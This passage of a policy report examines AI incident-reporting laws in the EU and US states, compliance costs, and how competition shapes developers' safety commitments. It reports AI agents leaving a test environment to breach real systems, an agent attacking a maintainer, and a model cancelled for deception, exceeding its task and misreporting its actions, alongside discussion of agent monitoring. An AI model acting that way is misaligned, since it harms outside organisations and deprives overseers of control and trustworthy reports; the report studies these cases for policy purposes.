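Only one of the three state laws, California's, was in force in July, but all three define a reportable incident in the same way. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, applied that definition to the Hugging Face case and concluded that the incident arguably did not meet it.

The definition has four categories. Three require actual harm, starting with bodily injury, and the breach injured nobody. The fourth covers deception by a model and sets three conditions:

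- The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The agents did bypass restrictions, but they may just have used every available means of finishing the task without trying to hide it.
- This happens outside a test designed to elicit such deception. The condition is arguably met, since OpenAI was testing hacking ability and did not expect an attack on a real company.
- The episode demonstrates a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to satisfy, because the damage was limited and a long way from mass harm.

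They object that a developer may need a full investigation to find out whether its model was deceptive or dangerous in this sense, although one purpose of a report is to start such an investigation. Even if the law had applied, OpenAI could have complied by reporting little more than a date and a short summary. The other cases do not fit the definition any better. As of late November, Fischer and Presta found that no such incident had clearly met the states' threshold.

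The table applies each law to the Hugging Face case as if it had been in force, counting from 20 July, when OpenAI linked its models to the breach.

| Law | In force in July 2026 | Reportable | Recipient | Deadline if reportable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Yes, but not yet enforceable | Disputed | AI Office | 25 July under the code |
| California | Yes | Doubtful | Office of Emergency Services | 4 August |
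| New York | No | Doubtful | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 23 July |
| Illinois | No | Doubtful | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 23 July |

### The dispute over EU law

Lawyers disagree about two points of EU law. One is whether the breach counts as a "serious incident". The AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death or serious harm to property, and Fischer and Presta argue that the Hugging Face case may not fit any of the listed harms. The Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but they are not binding. More detailed draft guidance on the term does not settle this because, as the law firm Freshfields points out, it covers only high-risk AI systems and not the separate duty on developers of general-purpose models.

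In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) disagrees and considers the case reportable, though similar incidents in future may not be. OpenAI would find it hard to dispute this because it signed the EU code, which treats serious cybersecurity breaches as reportable. A company that had not signed could more easily argue that no report was due.

The Act may also not apply to internal tests at all. Küsters notes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market and that the reporting duty applies to marketed models. OpenAI says the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype it never meant to release. But another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part, so the exemption may not cover the whole incident.

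The exemption is the more serious problem for the EU. Developers test their most capable models before release, often with safeguards switched off, and most of the 2026 cases happened during such work. If the exemption applies, EU law covers cybersecurity breaches but not those that occur during pre-release testing. The US state laws do cover internal use, but they generally require an injury.

### What the EU AI Office did

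When the Hugging Face case became public, the AI Office could not compel anyone to answer because its enforcement powers had not yet taken effect. OpenAI and Anthropic gave it documents voluntarily. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office sent developers its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information", on 24 August.

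The Commission has not named the recipients of its requests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified OpenAI and Anthropic in October. According to Constantin's summary of that report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the office had judged their voluntary documents insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. She had said in September that some developers did not receive a request because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them. It is therefore unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic received theirs in August or later.

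The confirmed step is a request for information, although Euronews described it as an investigation and Fischer and Presta wrote that the office had "opened an investigation". Such a request obliges a company to answer questions, but it is not a formal proceeding and does not mean that the company has broken the law. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told TNW that the Commission can fine a company simply for refusing a request or giving misleading answers.

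The later wiki report led to further contact. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, said that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the measures a company plans to take. By early December, no formal proceedings, order or fine had been made public in any of these cases. TNW reported that the enforcement unit had only 36 people when its powers began, so the lack of public action may reflect limited capacity as much as satisfaction with the answers.

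### What other governments asked for

Australia had no law requiring frontier developers to report incidents. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that Albanese complained to Altman about the late disclosure and described the breach in a speech at the United Nations. His government ordered a forensic investigation, set up a taskforce and began a rapid review by its agencies. Much of this effort went into learning facts that a good incident report would have contained. The breach also strengthened the government's case for a dedicated AI safety law in 2027.

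In the United States, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August over the Hugging Face case, and other state attorneys general asked it to preserve documents. A subpoena can obtain far more information than the short report California requires, but only once officials know that something has happened. Criminal law is also a poor substitute for mandatory reporting. Fischer and Presta point out that the main federal hacking statute requires proof that access was intentional, which is difficult to establish when an agent acted without instructions.

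### A proposed test for international escalation

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response. The three possible outcomes are "escalate", which means governments must coordinate; "alert", which means they should share information or offer help; and "discard", which means no international response is needed.

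Assessors first check that AI was a cause of the incident and that no exclusion applies, such as the one for military use. The incident then escalates immediately if a model has helped with a CBRN weapon, its weights have leaked, or its developer has lost control of it, even if nobody has been harmed.

If none of these applies, assessors look for earlier incidents with the same root cause and consider them together. They then identify the type of harm and rate its severity from 1 to 5. An incident escalates if it reaches level 4 ("severe") and governments must cooperate to contain it. Another criterion is whether permanent damage in one country affects others. Under the last criterion, a near miss leads to an alert if it reveals a weakness that other systems or countries may share.

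Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten incidents. Five qualified for escalation, two qualified for alerts and three were discarded. The results depended partly on judgement. Sexualised deepfakes and psychological harm from chatbots both qualified for escalation, although neither reached level 4 in any single category of harm. Gomez and colleagues would prefer measurable triggers like those in the EU's rules for financial firms, which include a technical failure that affects more than 100,000 clients.

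None of the cases above were among the ten incidents, so how to classify them is a matter of interpretation. The Hugging Face case would probably escalate, because OpenAI's agents left their test environment and acted on outside systems for days before the company understood what was happening. The Medicare breach could escalate for the same reason. But if "loss of control" means that the developer cannot stop the model, neither case qualifies, and both would probably produce an alert, since the known damage falls well short of severe.

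One of the ten test incidents supports this narrower reading. An autonomous coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work. Gomez and colleagues listed this under loss of control, but it produced only an alert. The Gemini and Anthropic cases also look like alerts, because they revealed a weakness in testing that several developers shared. The wiki did no measurable damage, but agents used it for two months, so it could fit any of the three categories, depending on how an assessor defines control.

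Even an alert would have told other governments more than the US state laws required OpenAI to tell anyone.

### What harmonised rules would have changed

Harmonising the three state laws would have made almost no difference to these cases. The laws' definitions already match, so all three have the same gap, and a shorter deadline would not affect incidents they do not cover.

A common minimum based on the EU code would have done more, especially for Australia. If OpenAI had been required to report the Medicare breach to Australia within five days of recording it, the government would have known by 17 August instead of 10 September. Such a rule would also need to specify which country receives the report, because under the code companies report to the AI Office in Brussels, and the victims may be elsewhere. Arnold and Llerena note that the AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information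 with other countries under suitable agreements. An agreed government contact point would also have helped, because the prime minister's office learned of the email more than a week after it reached Canberra.

Under a shared deadline, US officials would have received notice of the Hugging Face case as early as the Commission did, but not necessarily the missing details. The code calls for a first notice within days and a full report later, which suits an incident whose causes take weeks to establish. Regulators would still need the power and staff to challenge an incomplete account, as the AI Office began to do in August.

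The Gemini case required a broader definition of a reportable event. Arnold and Llerena suggest that developers should report events that are unexpected, show advanced capabilities in areas such as hacking, or reveal safety or security failures. Under that approach, entering a real company's systems during a test would be reportable whatever the developer thought of the model's intentions. Governments could keep the first report short so that the broader definition did not create too much paperwork for them. A common rule with this definition would also have removed Google's option of staying silent while its competitors disclosed.

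No reporting rule would have revealed the Medicare breach in June, because OpenAI did not know about it. Discovering it earlier would have required better monitoring of agents during tests. A government that wants every developer to monitor agents this way has to set a safety standard as well as a reporting requirement.

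## What overlapping reporting rules cost companies

A developer that sells its model in several jurisdictions may have to describe the same risk test or incident to several governments. Harmonisation would plausibly save much of this work, but few people have measured what AI reporting costs, and most published figures are rough guesses.

### Estimates for AI reporting

The closest official estimate of the reporting burden on frontier developers comes from a rule that the US Department of Commerce proposed in September 2024. The rule would have required companies to report every quarter on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and on very large computing clusters. In the Federal Register (2024), the department estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year across all companies. It expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies, all "well-resourced".

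*How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) divides the department's total of 5,000 hours among 15 companies, which gives 333 hours each. If only five companies had to report, each would spend 1,000 hours. Trade groups told the department that its total was far too low, though they represent the kind of company that would have to report. Peko Wan, who runs a crypto payments company, suggested a cost of $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company. Rinehart also asked three language models to play a compliance officer, and their first-year estimates ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours. Wan and the models lacked access to a frontier developer's compliance records, so their figures add little to the department's estimate.

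Official estimates are unreliable too. In a 2018 review cited by Rinehart, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal agencies, examined 200 paperwork estimates. One estimate was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours.

The table compares three versions of the cost with a developer's annual revenue. The heavier duties in the three US states begin at $500 million in revenue. The hourly rate of $100.61 is the one that economists working for California used for lawyers when they estimated the cost of the state's new privacy rules.

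| Yearly cost to one company | Basis | Share of $500 million | Share of $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $33,500 | Commerce Department total, split 15 ways | 0.007% | 0.0003% |
| $503,000 | Commerce Department total, all on one company | 0.1% | 0.005% |
| $815,500 | Wan's upper figure | 0.16% | 0.008% |

Outside lawyers charge much more than this, but even at $1,000 an hour, a company that did all 5,000 hours of work alone would spend $5 million, or 1 percent of $500 million. These estimates cover only paperwork and exclude the cost of the safety tests.

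*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites higher estimates for the EU, where complying with the AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems or add as much as 17 percent to development costs. These figures include the cost of changing the product as well as reporting. They also seem to be for small projects, since €400,000 is 17 percent of about €2.4 million. By comparison, *SB 53 FAQs*, written about an earlier version of the Californian bill, puts the cost of a training run at the frontier threshold in the high tens of millions of dollars.

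### One model release under four sets of rules

Suppose that in 2028, when all the Illinois duties will apply, a large developer releases a model in the EU, California, New York and Illinois. It would need the following documents.

| Document | Where it is due | How much the developer can reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Three states | Unchanged, if it is detailed enough for New York |
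| Full safety framework | EU | Adapt: restore redactions, add harmful manipulation and human-led cyberattacks |
| Published model report | Three states | Unchanged or nearly so |
| Full model report | EU | Adapt: add the argument for accepting the risks, test samples and outside evaluations |
| Internal-use risk summary | Three states | Same text, but three confidential filings |
| Disclosure statement | New York, Illinois | Adapt to each state |
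| Technical documentation | EU | Unique |
| Copyright policy | EU | Unique |
| Compliance audit | Illinois | Unique |

A company that wrote separate documents for each jurisdiction would produce 16. It could manage with ten by preparing full versions for the EU and redacted ones for the states. Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, describes compliance teams facing the same choice between a package built for Europe alone and one that regulators elsewhere can also interpret and accept.

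Further harmonisation would therefore save companies less than one might expect from the number of laws. The clearest remaining waste is in the internal-use summaries. By default, a developer files one every three months in each of three states, or 12 a year, and a shared portal would reduce that to four.

Using the same safety framework in Europe and California also creates legal work. California can fine a large developer for violating its own framework, but what counts as a violation is still unclear, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). A commitment written for European officials becomes enforceable in California once the company includes it in the framework it publishes there. Lawyers will want to check each sentence against both laws, even if the wording is identical.

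### The record in cyber incident reporting

Companies have reported cyberattacks to several regulators at once for years, which is the closest available precedent for overlapping AI reporting rules. In 2023, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) counted 45 federal cyber reporting requirements run by 22 agencies, according to Insurance Journal's *US Federal Agencies Aim to Streamline 'Hodgepodge' of Cyber Reporting Rules* (2023). *DHS Calls for Critical Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting* (2023), an alert from the law firm Wiley, puts the total at 52 with proposed rules included. No single company is likely to face all of them, because they cover different industries.

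DHS identified differences in definitions, reporting mechanisms, deadlines and content as the main obstacles, according to TechTarget. The AI laws differ in the same four ways. Federal News Network reported that DHS recommended a model definition of a reportable incident and a common form that organisations could use for different agencies.

Progress since then has been slow. CIRCIA, which Congress had already passed in 2022, requires operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) noted that the agency responsible missed its statutory deadline for the detailed rule. The rule was still awaiting White House review on 10 November 2026, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate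 Waits* (2026).

The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said in September that officials had paid "a lot of attention" to fitting the CIRCIA rule into existing requirements (Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026)). But unless other agencies accept CIRCIA reports in place of their own, the rule will add another reporting duty. Three years after the DHS count, the United States still has no savings to measure. Geller (2026), in *GAO report spotlights industry's concerns about overlapping cybersecurity regulations*, reported the same month that representatives of three infrastructure sectors were still describing conflicting and redundant rules.

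### Common forms

In April 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published the Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE), a common format for reporting cyberattacks and other operational failures. According to a summary by the Bank for International Settlements, *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE)* (2026), it contains 87 items of information, 39 of them optional, covering who is reporting, what happened, how bad it was, and the causes and lessons. A computer can read the format, so a bank could fill in several countries' forms from one set of data.

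FIRE is voluntary, so national regulators decide how much of it, if any, to adopt (A&O Shearman, *FSB publishes finalised format for FIRE framework*, 2025). Britain's financial regulators have aligned their new incident form with it. Under the FCA's *PS26/2* (2026), a firm will make a single submission, whichever of the three UK regulators it is for. The rules apply from 18 March 2027, so they have not yet reduced firms' work. The Financial Stability Board (2025) plans to review experience with FIRE at a workshop in 2027.

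The British consultation also shows the limits of a common form. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS7/26* (2026), some firms asked for fixed reporting thresholds like those in the EU's rules for financial companies. The regulator refused because the same incident can matter more at one firm than at another. A bank may soon fill in similar forms in London and Frankfurt but still have to decide separately whether to report an incident to each regulator.

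Several firms also thought the rules would cost more than the regulator had estimated, and some said that the EU's equivalent rules had cost them much more. The regulator, which had based its estimate on past reporting costs and a random sample of firms, replied that its critics had offered no new numbers. It did, however, make the rules cheaper in response to the consultation by merging three planned reports into one form and dropping some of the questions.

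### One portal

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a single entry point where companies would report an incident once and the system would pass the report to every authority concerned. The proposal is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would run the entry point.

A shared portal saves companies from submitting the same report repeatedly, but each law can still require different information. NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity law, would keep its existing reporting triggers, required contents and deadlines, according to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus and incident reporting* lists six laws whose reports would go through the portal, including the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, but not the AI Act.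 A frontier developer that suffered a data breach through its own model could therefore still have to report separately to the AI Office.

EU governments agreed their negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026, and talks with the European Parliament come next (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). The often-quoted saving of €5 billion by 2029 is for the whole package, which also changes cookie and data rules (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The industry association DIGITALEUROPE welcomed the attempt to deal with the proliferation of portals but called the package "largely an administrative clean-up" (*Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now*, 2026).

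### Accepting compliance with another law

Equivalence clauses can remove a reporting duty altogether by letting a company comply with another rule instead. So far the clauses in the three state laws have saved companies nothing, because there is no federal AI incident rule for the states to accept in place of their own. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) would be a poor substitute, since it covers cyberattacks on infrastructure and not, for example, a model that deceives its developer.

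State legislators could extend the clauses to foreign rules such as the EU's, but they would be relying on foreign officials to enforce those rules. Illinois could treat a breach of the European rule as a breach of state law, as it does with federal rules, but its officials might not find out about the breach because the European reports are confidential.

### The case for keeping the rules different

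Governments do not yet know which reporting rules work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) considers it too early to assess in detail how the new transparency laws will affect companies' risk management or the risks themselves. While the rules differ, officials can compare them. Illinois will require audits from 2028, but California won't. If the auditors find breaches that nobody could have found in the published documents, California will have good reason to copy Illinois. An early agreement on identical rules could have prevented Illinois from trying audits.

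Harmonising early can also spread a mistake across jurisdictions. The three states' shared definition of a reportable incident would probably have missed the Hugging Face breach, but the EU code defines incidents differently, which at least gave one regulator a basis for expecting a report.

However, governments can learn from variety only if they can tell the effects of different laws apart. The legal scholar Anu Bradford observes in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) that companies such as Apple and Microsoft broadly apply the GDPR worldwide, partly because separate policies for each market cost too much. If a developer improves its safeguards for Europe and sells the same model in California, nobody can confidently attribute the improvement to either law. It is easier to compare the reports, for instance by checking which government learned more about an incident and how soon. Even this requires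 some shared definitions, because two governments that count different events cannot usefully compare their totals.

The best compromise is probably to harmonise the vocabulary and the basic incident form now, and to leave the rules on audits and publication open. Healey (2026), in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, argues that policymakers who want to harmonise cyber reporting need to tie it to public policy purposes. For AI, a quick warning to other companies and a full analysis of causes serve different purposes, so governments could share a form for the warnings and experiment with the analyses. They can also schedule reviews, as Britain's financial regulators have done, setting theirs for two years after their rules take effect.

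### Who gains from cheaper compliance

Writing a safety framework takes about the same effort whatever a company's revenue, so fixed costs favour large firms. Wan's upper figure of $815,500 is 0.16 percent of revenue for a company earning $500 million and 1.6 percent for one earning $50 million. The US states largely avoid this problem by exempting smaller developers from most duties. If they matched the EU, which decides who is covered mainly by how much computation was used to train a model, harmonisation could raise costs for small developers while lowering them for large ones.

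The savings from harmonisation look too small to change how large developers compete. Suppose a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue spends $815,500 a year on each of four sets of rules, and harmonisation removes three of them. It would save about $2.4 million a year, which is roughly two hours of revenue. If an extra month of safety testing cost it only 1 percent of that month's revenue, it would lose $8.3 million, more than three times the saving, so the saving does little to offset the incentive to skip the testing.

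Harmonised forms could improve safety during an incident, when the people who understand the problem must also explain it to regulators. Three respondents to the British consultation objected to diverting incident staff to data collection. Filing one form instead of four would give those staff more time to contain the damage.

Reducing overlap could also affect competition if it shortened the wait before a release. If other governments required their own outside evaluations and ran them one after another, each could delay a release by about a month, based on the 20 business days that the EU code recommends. If governments accepted one another's results, companies would lose fewer weeks of sales and have less reason to resist testing. Governments would first have to agree on who may evaluate a model and what counts as passing.

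## How AI companies behave when competitors are not bound

If competitive pressure weakens precautions, the effect should be visible in the promises AI companies make and in what they do when a promise becomes hard to keep. Several developers' safety frameworks take rivals' behaviour into account, and in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each faced a difficult choice about slowing down.

### Clauses that depend on rivals

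Since April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has allowed the company to lower its safeguards against a type of risk if another developer builds or releases a model that is dangerous in that way without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the facts rigorously, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce it publicly. It also promises to "keep our safeguards at a level more protective than the other AI developer".

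This last condition requires OpenAI to stay more careful than the least careful company, whose conduct can therefore still influence OpenAI's standard. If every developer had the same clause, one reckless release could allow all the others to lower their standards to just above the reckless company's. Rivals can also affect OpenAI's ordinary decisions, because its safety advisers consider the risk that other companies' models already pose when judging whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The framework does not require a public announcement each time they take that risk into account.

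Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework was vaguer. The company recommended some precautions for the whole industry, and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them too. Google DeepMind (2025) later added explicit decisions about whether a risk is acceptable, and in April 2026 the company added a new set of capability levels to track.

A footnote in Anthropic's October 2024 policy also allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. In that case Anthropic would acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate. In February, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) introduced the current approach, which sets out three situations in which competitors' conduct determines what the company will do. The first two concern "highly capable" models, which for now means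 models that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments | Match or exceed their protection, and delay if necessary |
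| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these commitments requires a delay when several companies are closely matched and one of them cannot show that its model is safe. Competitive pressure is also likely to be strongest in that situation.

The second commitment closely resembles the assurance game, in which each player is careful as long as the others are. It applies only if Anthropic has "strong evidence" about every relevant competitor. Comparable public reports, checked by outsiders, could supply that evidence, whereas confidential filings to the EU's AI Office could not. However, a truthful report that a competitor's safeguards are weak would release Anthropic from the commitment. Harmonised reporting would therefore help only if the reports showed that all the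 relevant companies were careful, and Anthropic might be unable to establish this if even one developer were outside the rules.

### Anthropic's abandoned pledge to pause

Under the safety levels in Anthropic's original 2023 policy, quoted by PC Gamer, the company had to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes the commitment as covering both development and deployment. Anthropic removed the commitment on 24 February 2026.

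The company argued mainly that a pause by one company could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and a careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. According to Firstpost, the company also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

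But competition was not the only reason. Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before the studies finished. Anthropic also doubted that any company could meet the highest security standard alone, citing a RAND report that described protection against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

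In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many close observers believe Anthropic broke its commitments. Some concluded that no AI company's safety promises deserve trust. If a company that presents itself as unusually careful can drop its central promise before keeping it requires a sacrifice, competitors have little reason to rely on the next one. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, but this is true of any company and gives competitors no assurance.

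The new policy requires more disclosure. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, grades its progress towards public safety goals, and must obtain outside review of some reports about highly capable models. But the company also commits itself to less than before. A transparency score would count the added disclosure as an improvement and could miss the weaker commitments entirely.

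The episode is good evidence that fear of rivals can weaken a promise, but not that Anthropic released a model it considered too dangerous. The company wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". In May 2025 it had introduced stronger protections against biological and chemical weapons on its own, at what it called a reasonable cost. It would prefer governments to oversee all the relevant developers, and it wants countries to "harmonize their governance, including standards of evidence".

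### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 suggests that competition does not always defeat caution. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the press that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala) adds that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within its authorised task and the other of reporting its own actions accurately.

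No law set a pass mark for those tests. OpenAI cancelled its model even though its competitors were not bound to cancel one with similar results.

Several things made it easier for OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, though. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company had released GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two more models the week before. OpenAI was therefore giving up an upgrade when it already had a strong product on sale. It had claimed that GPT-6 Astra surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). The wait for an upgrade was also short, as Mowshowitz's newsletter recorded the release of GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

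Customers also have their own reasons to avoid an agent that deceives them or uses applications without permission, so safety and commercial interest partly aligned in this case. They might not align for a model that served its users well but made a biological attack easier.

OpenAI's slowdown in August was more disruptive. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking abilities, so it slowed development until the safeguards were ready, as its own framework required. It then paused about two weeks of training for deployment and put its largest training run on hold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, also describes monitoring meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes, which adds roughly 20 percent to the computation needed. OpenAI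 now requires this monitoring whenever it uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its most capable models.

That is a large sacrifice to make without knowing whether rivals will do the same. But OpenAI was also responding to the Hugging Face breach, which its monitoring had not covered. TechSpot noted that OpenAI's announcement came just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders threatened Senate action against companies that did not slow down. OpenAI may have feared regulation, lawsuits and another public failure more than it feared falling behind.

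OpenAI later said that pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models set it back competitively, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The two companies' decisions are compatible because Anthropic gave up a promise that might have been very damaging to keep in future situations, while OpenAI accepted a limited delay when it already had evidence of a problem. Competitive pressure seems strong enough to discourage open-ended commitments, though a company can still resist it in a particular case.

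### Scores for disclosure and kept promises

In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues scored 13 developers on 100 indicators covering how a company builds its main model, the model's properties and risks, and how people use it. A developer earns a point for each indicator it satisfies through public information.

| Edition | Developers | Average score out of 100 |
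|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 |
| 2025 | 13 | 40 |

The rise in 2024 came largely from information that companies disclosed during the scoring process, which suggests that public comparison can lead companies to reveal facts they would not have volunteered. The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because the researchers changed the indicators and added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

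Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies disclose enough to avoid an embarrassingly low score but have little incentive to lead. This resembles the matching behaviour in the AI race experiment. If they are right, a compulsory minimum would be more useful than another request for voluntary disclosure. Disclosure was weakest on training data, computing power and the effects of models after release. The severe-risk laws omit much of this, so even full compliance might not raise scores much.

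*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared the public conduct of 16 companies with eight commitments they had made to the Biden administration from 2023 onwards. The average score was 53 percent, and OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

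A zero means that the researchers found no qualifying public evidence, so a company could have good security and still score zero. The study also covers only one point in time, so it cannot show a trend. It does show that outsiders could not confirm nearly half of what the companies had promised. Vague wording or neglect could explain this just as well as competition could.

Companies also report on themselves. Before the Paris AI summit in February 2025, OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) described its progress on the promises made at the Bletchley and Seoul summits. Such updates are a useful source of facts, but companies have much more at stake than the students in the climate experiment, who rated themselves more highly than their fellow group members rated them.

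### Before and after the laws

Most leading developers published safety frameworks before any law required them to. By METR's count, twelve companies had published one by December 2025, the month before SB 53 took effect. Sixteen companies had promised frameworks at the Seoul summit in 2024, and four more joined later. Voluntary pressure was therefore enough to get frameworks from a majority of the companies that promised them, but not from all.

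The EU's Code of Practice offers a different test because signing was voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were among the signatories that the European Commission listed in August 2025. Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. No major Chinese developer was on that first list. Most large Western companies accepted the code even though a serious competitor had publicly declined. However, they may have valued it as a clear way to comply with the AI Act, which also applied to Meta. Their signatures are therefore weak evidence that they would accept a burdensome safety rule that a serious competitor had declined.

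OpenAI's documents contain a more specific sign that law changes what companies report. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its voluntary framework covers. Fortune (2025) reported the objection that this replaced mandatory testing for disinformation risks with voluntary consideration. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, which addresses California's law and the EU code and covers harmful manipulation. Only the EU code requires companies to cover that risk, so the code is the most likely reason the topic returned. This is a change only in what the company assesses and writes about.

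Having a separate document for legal compliance may encourage companies to keep their more ambitious promises out of it. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's older framework will continue to cover practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic likewise keeps a compliance framework separate from its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. California can enforce a published framework, so companies have a reason to include only what the law requires in the compliance document. Neither company has given this as its motive, and a separate document may just be easier for regulators to use. A court might still have to decide whether the voluntary promises are enforceable.

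The fullest assessment of SB 53 so far is *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. It describes the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the reasons for it, and public bodies gain some power to check. The paper calls the law a critical first step, but concludes that California still needs to strengthen independent evaluation, ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and decide how detailed frameworks should be and which companies have to write them.

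These unfinished tasks matter more than the number of frameworks on companies' websites, because a competitor can learn very little from a vague and unchecked framework. Singer and colleagues have close links to the people they write about. One of them has since joined Anthropic, another now works for the California office that receives incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

Comparing companies before and after a law cannot isolate its effect for several reasons:

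- Companies prepare early. Some of the frameworks published in 2025 may have anticipated laws that were still being drafted.
- The laws copied the companies. GovAI notes that voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the EU, so a framework that matches the law may be the law's source.
- Other things changed at the same time. The 2026 breaches, more capable models and the US government's export controls all gave developers new reasons to be careful or to disclose more.
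- There is no good comparison group. California's law covers nearly all the leading American developers, and Chinese developers differ from them in too many ways.

Researchers could get a better estimate by following the same companies over time and comparing items the law requires with items it does not. If a developer began publishing more about catastrophic risk but no more about its training data, the law would be a plausible cause. This comparison would measure only disclosure, so researchers would need separate evidence that the company had become more cautious.

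### The chief executives' proposals

In the summer of 2026, the heads of three competing developers asked for stronger rules than they already had. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic each published a plan within five weeks. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) found that all three want independent outsiders to test frontier models before release. They also want one central authority to write the standards, certify developers and limit who can use the most dangerous models. All three would apply the rules only to the few most powerful models and put the United States in charge.

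Amodei and OpenAI disagree about how much power the government should have. Amodei proposes a federal agency modelled on the aviation regulator, with authority to block releases. OpenAI has asked for mandatory national rules and is trying to build voluntary standards in the meantime. Lehane (2026) set out this position for the company in September in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. He also called for compatible international standards on when development should slow or stop, and wrote that harmonisation "does not mean freezing requirements in place".

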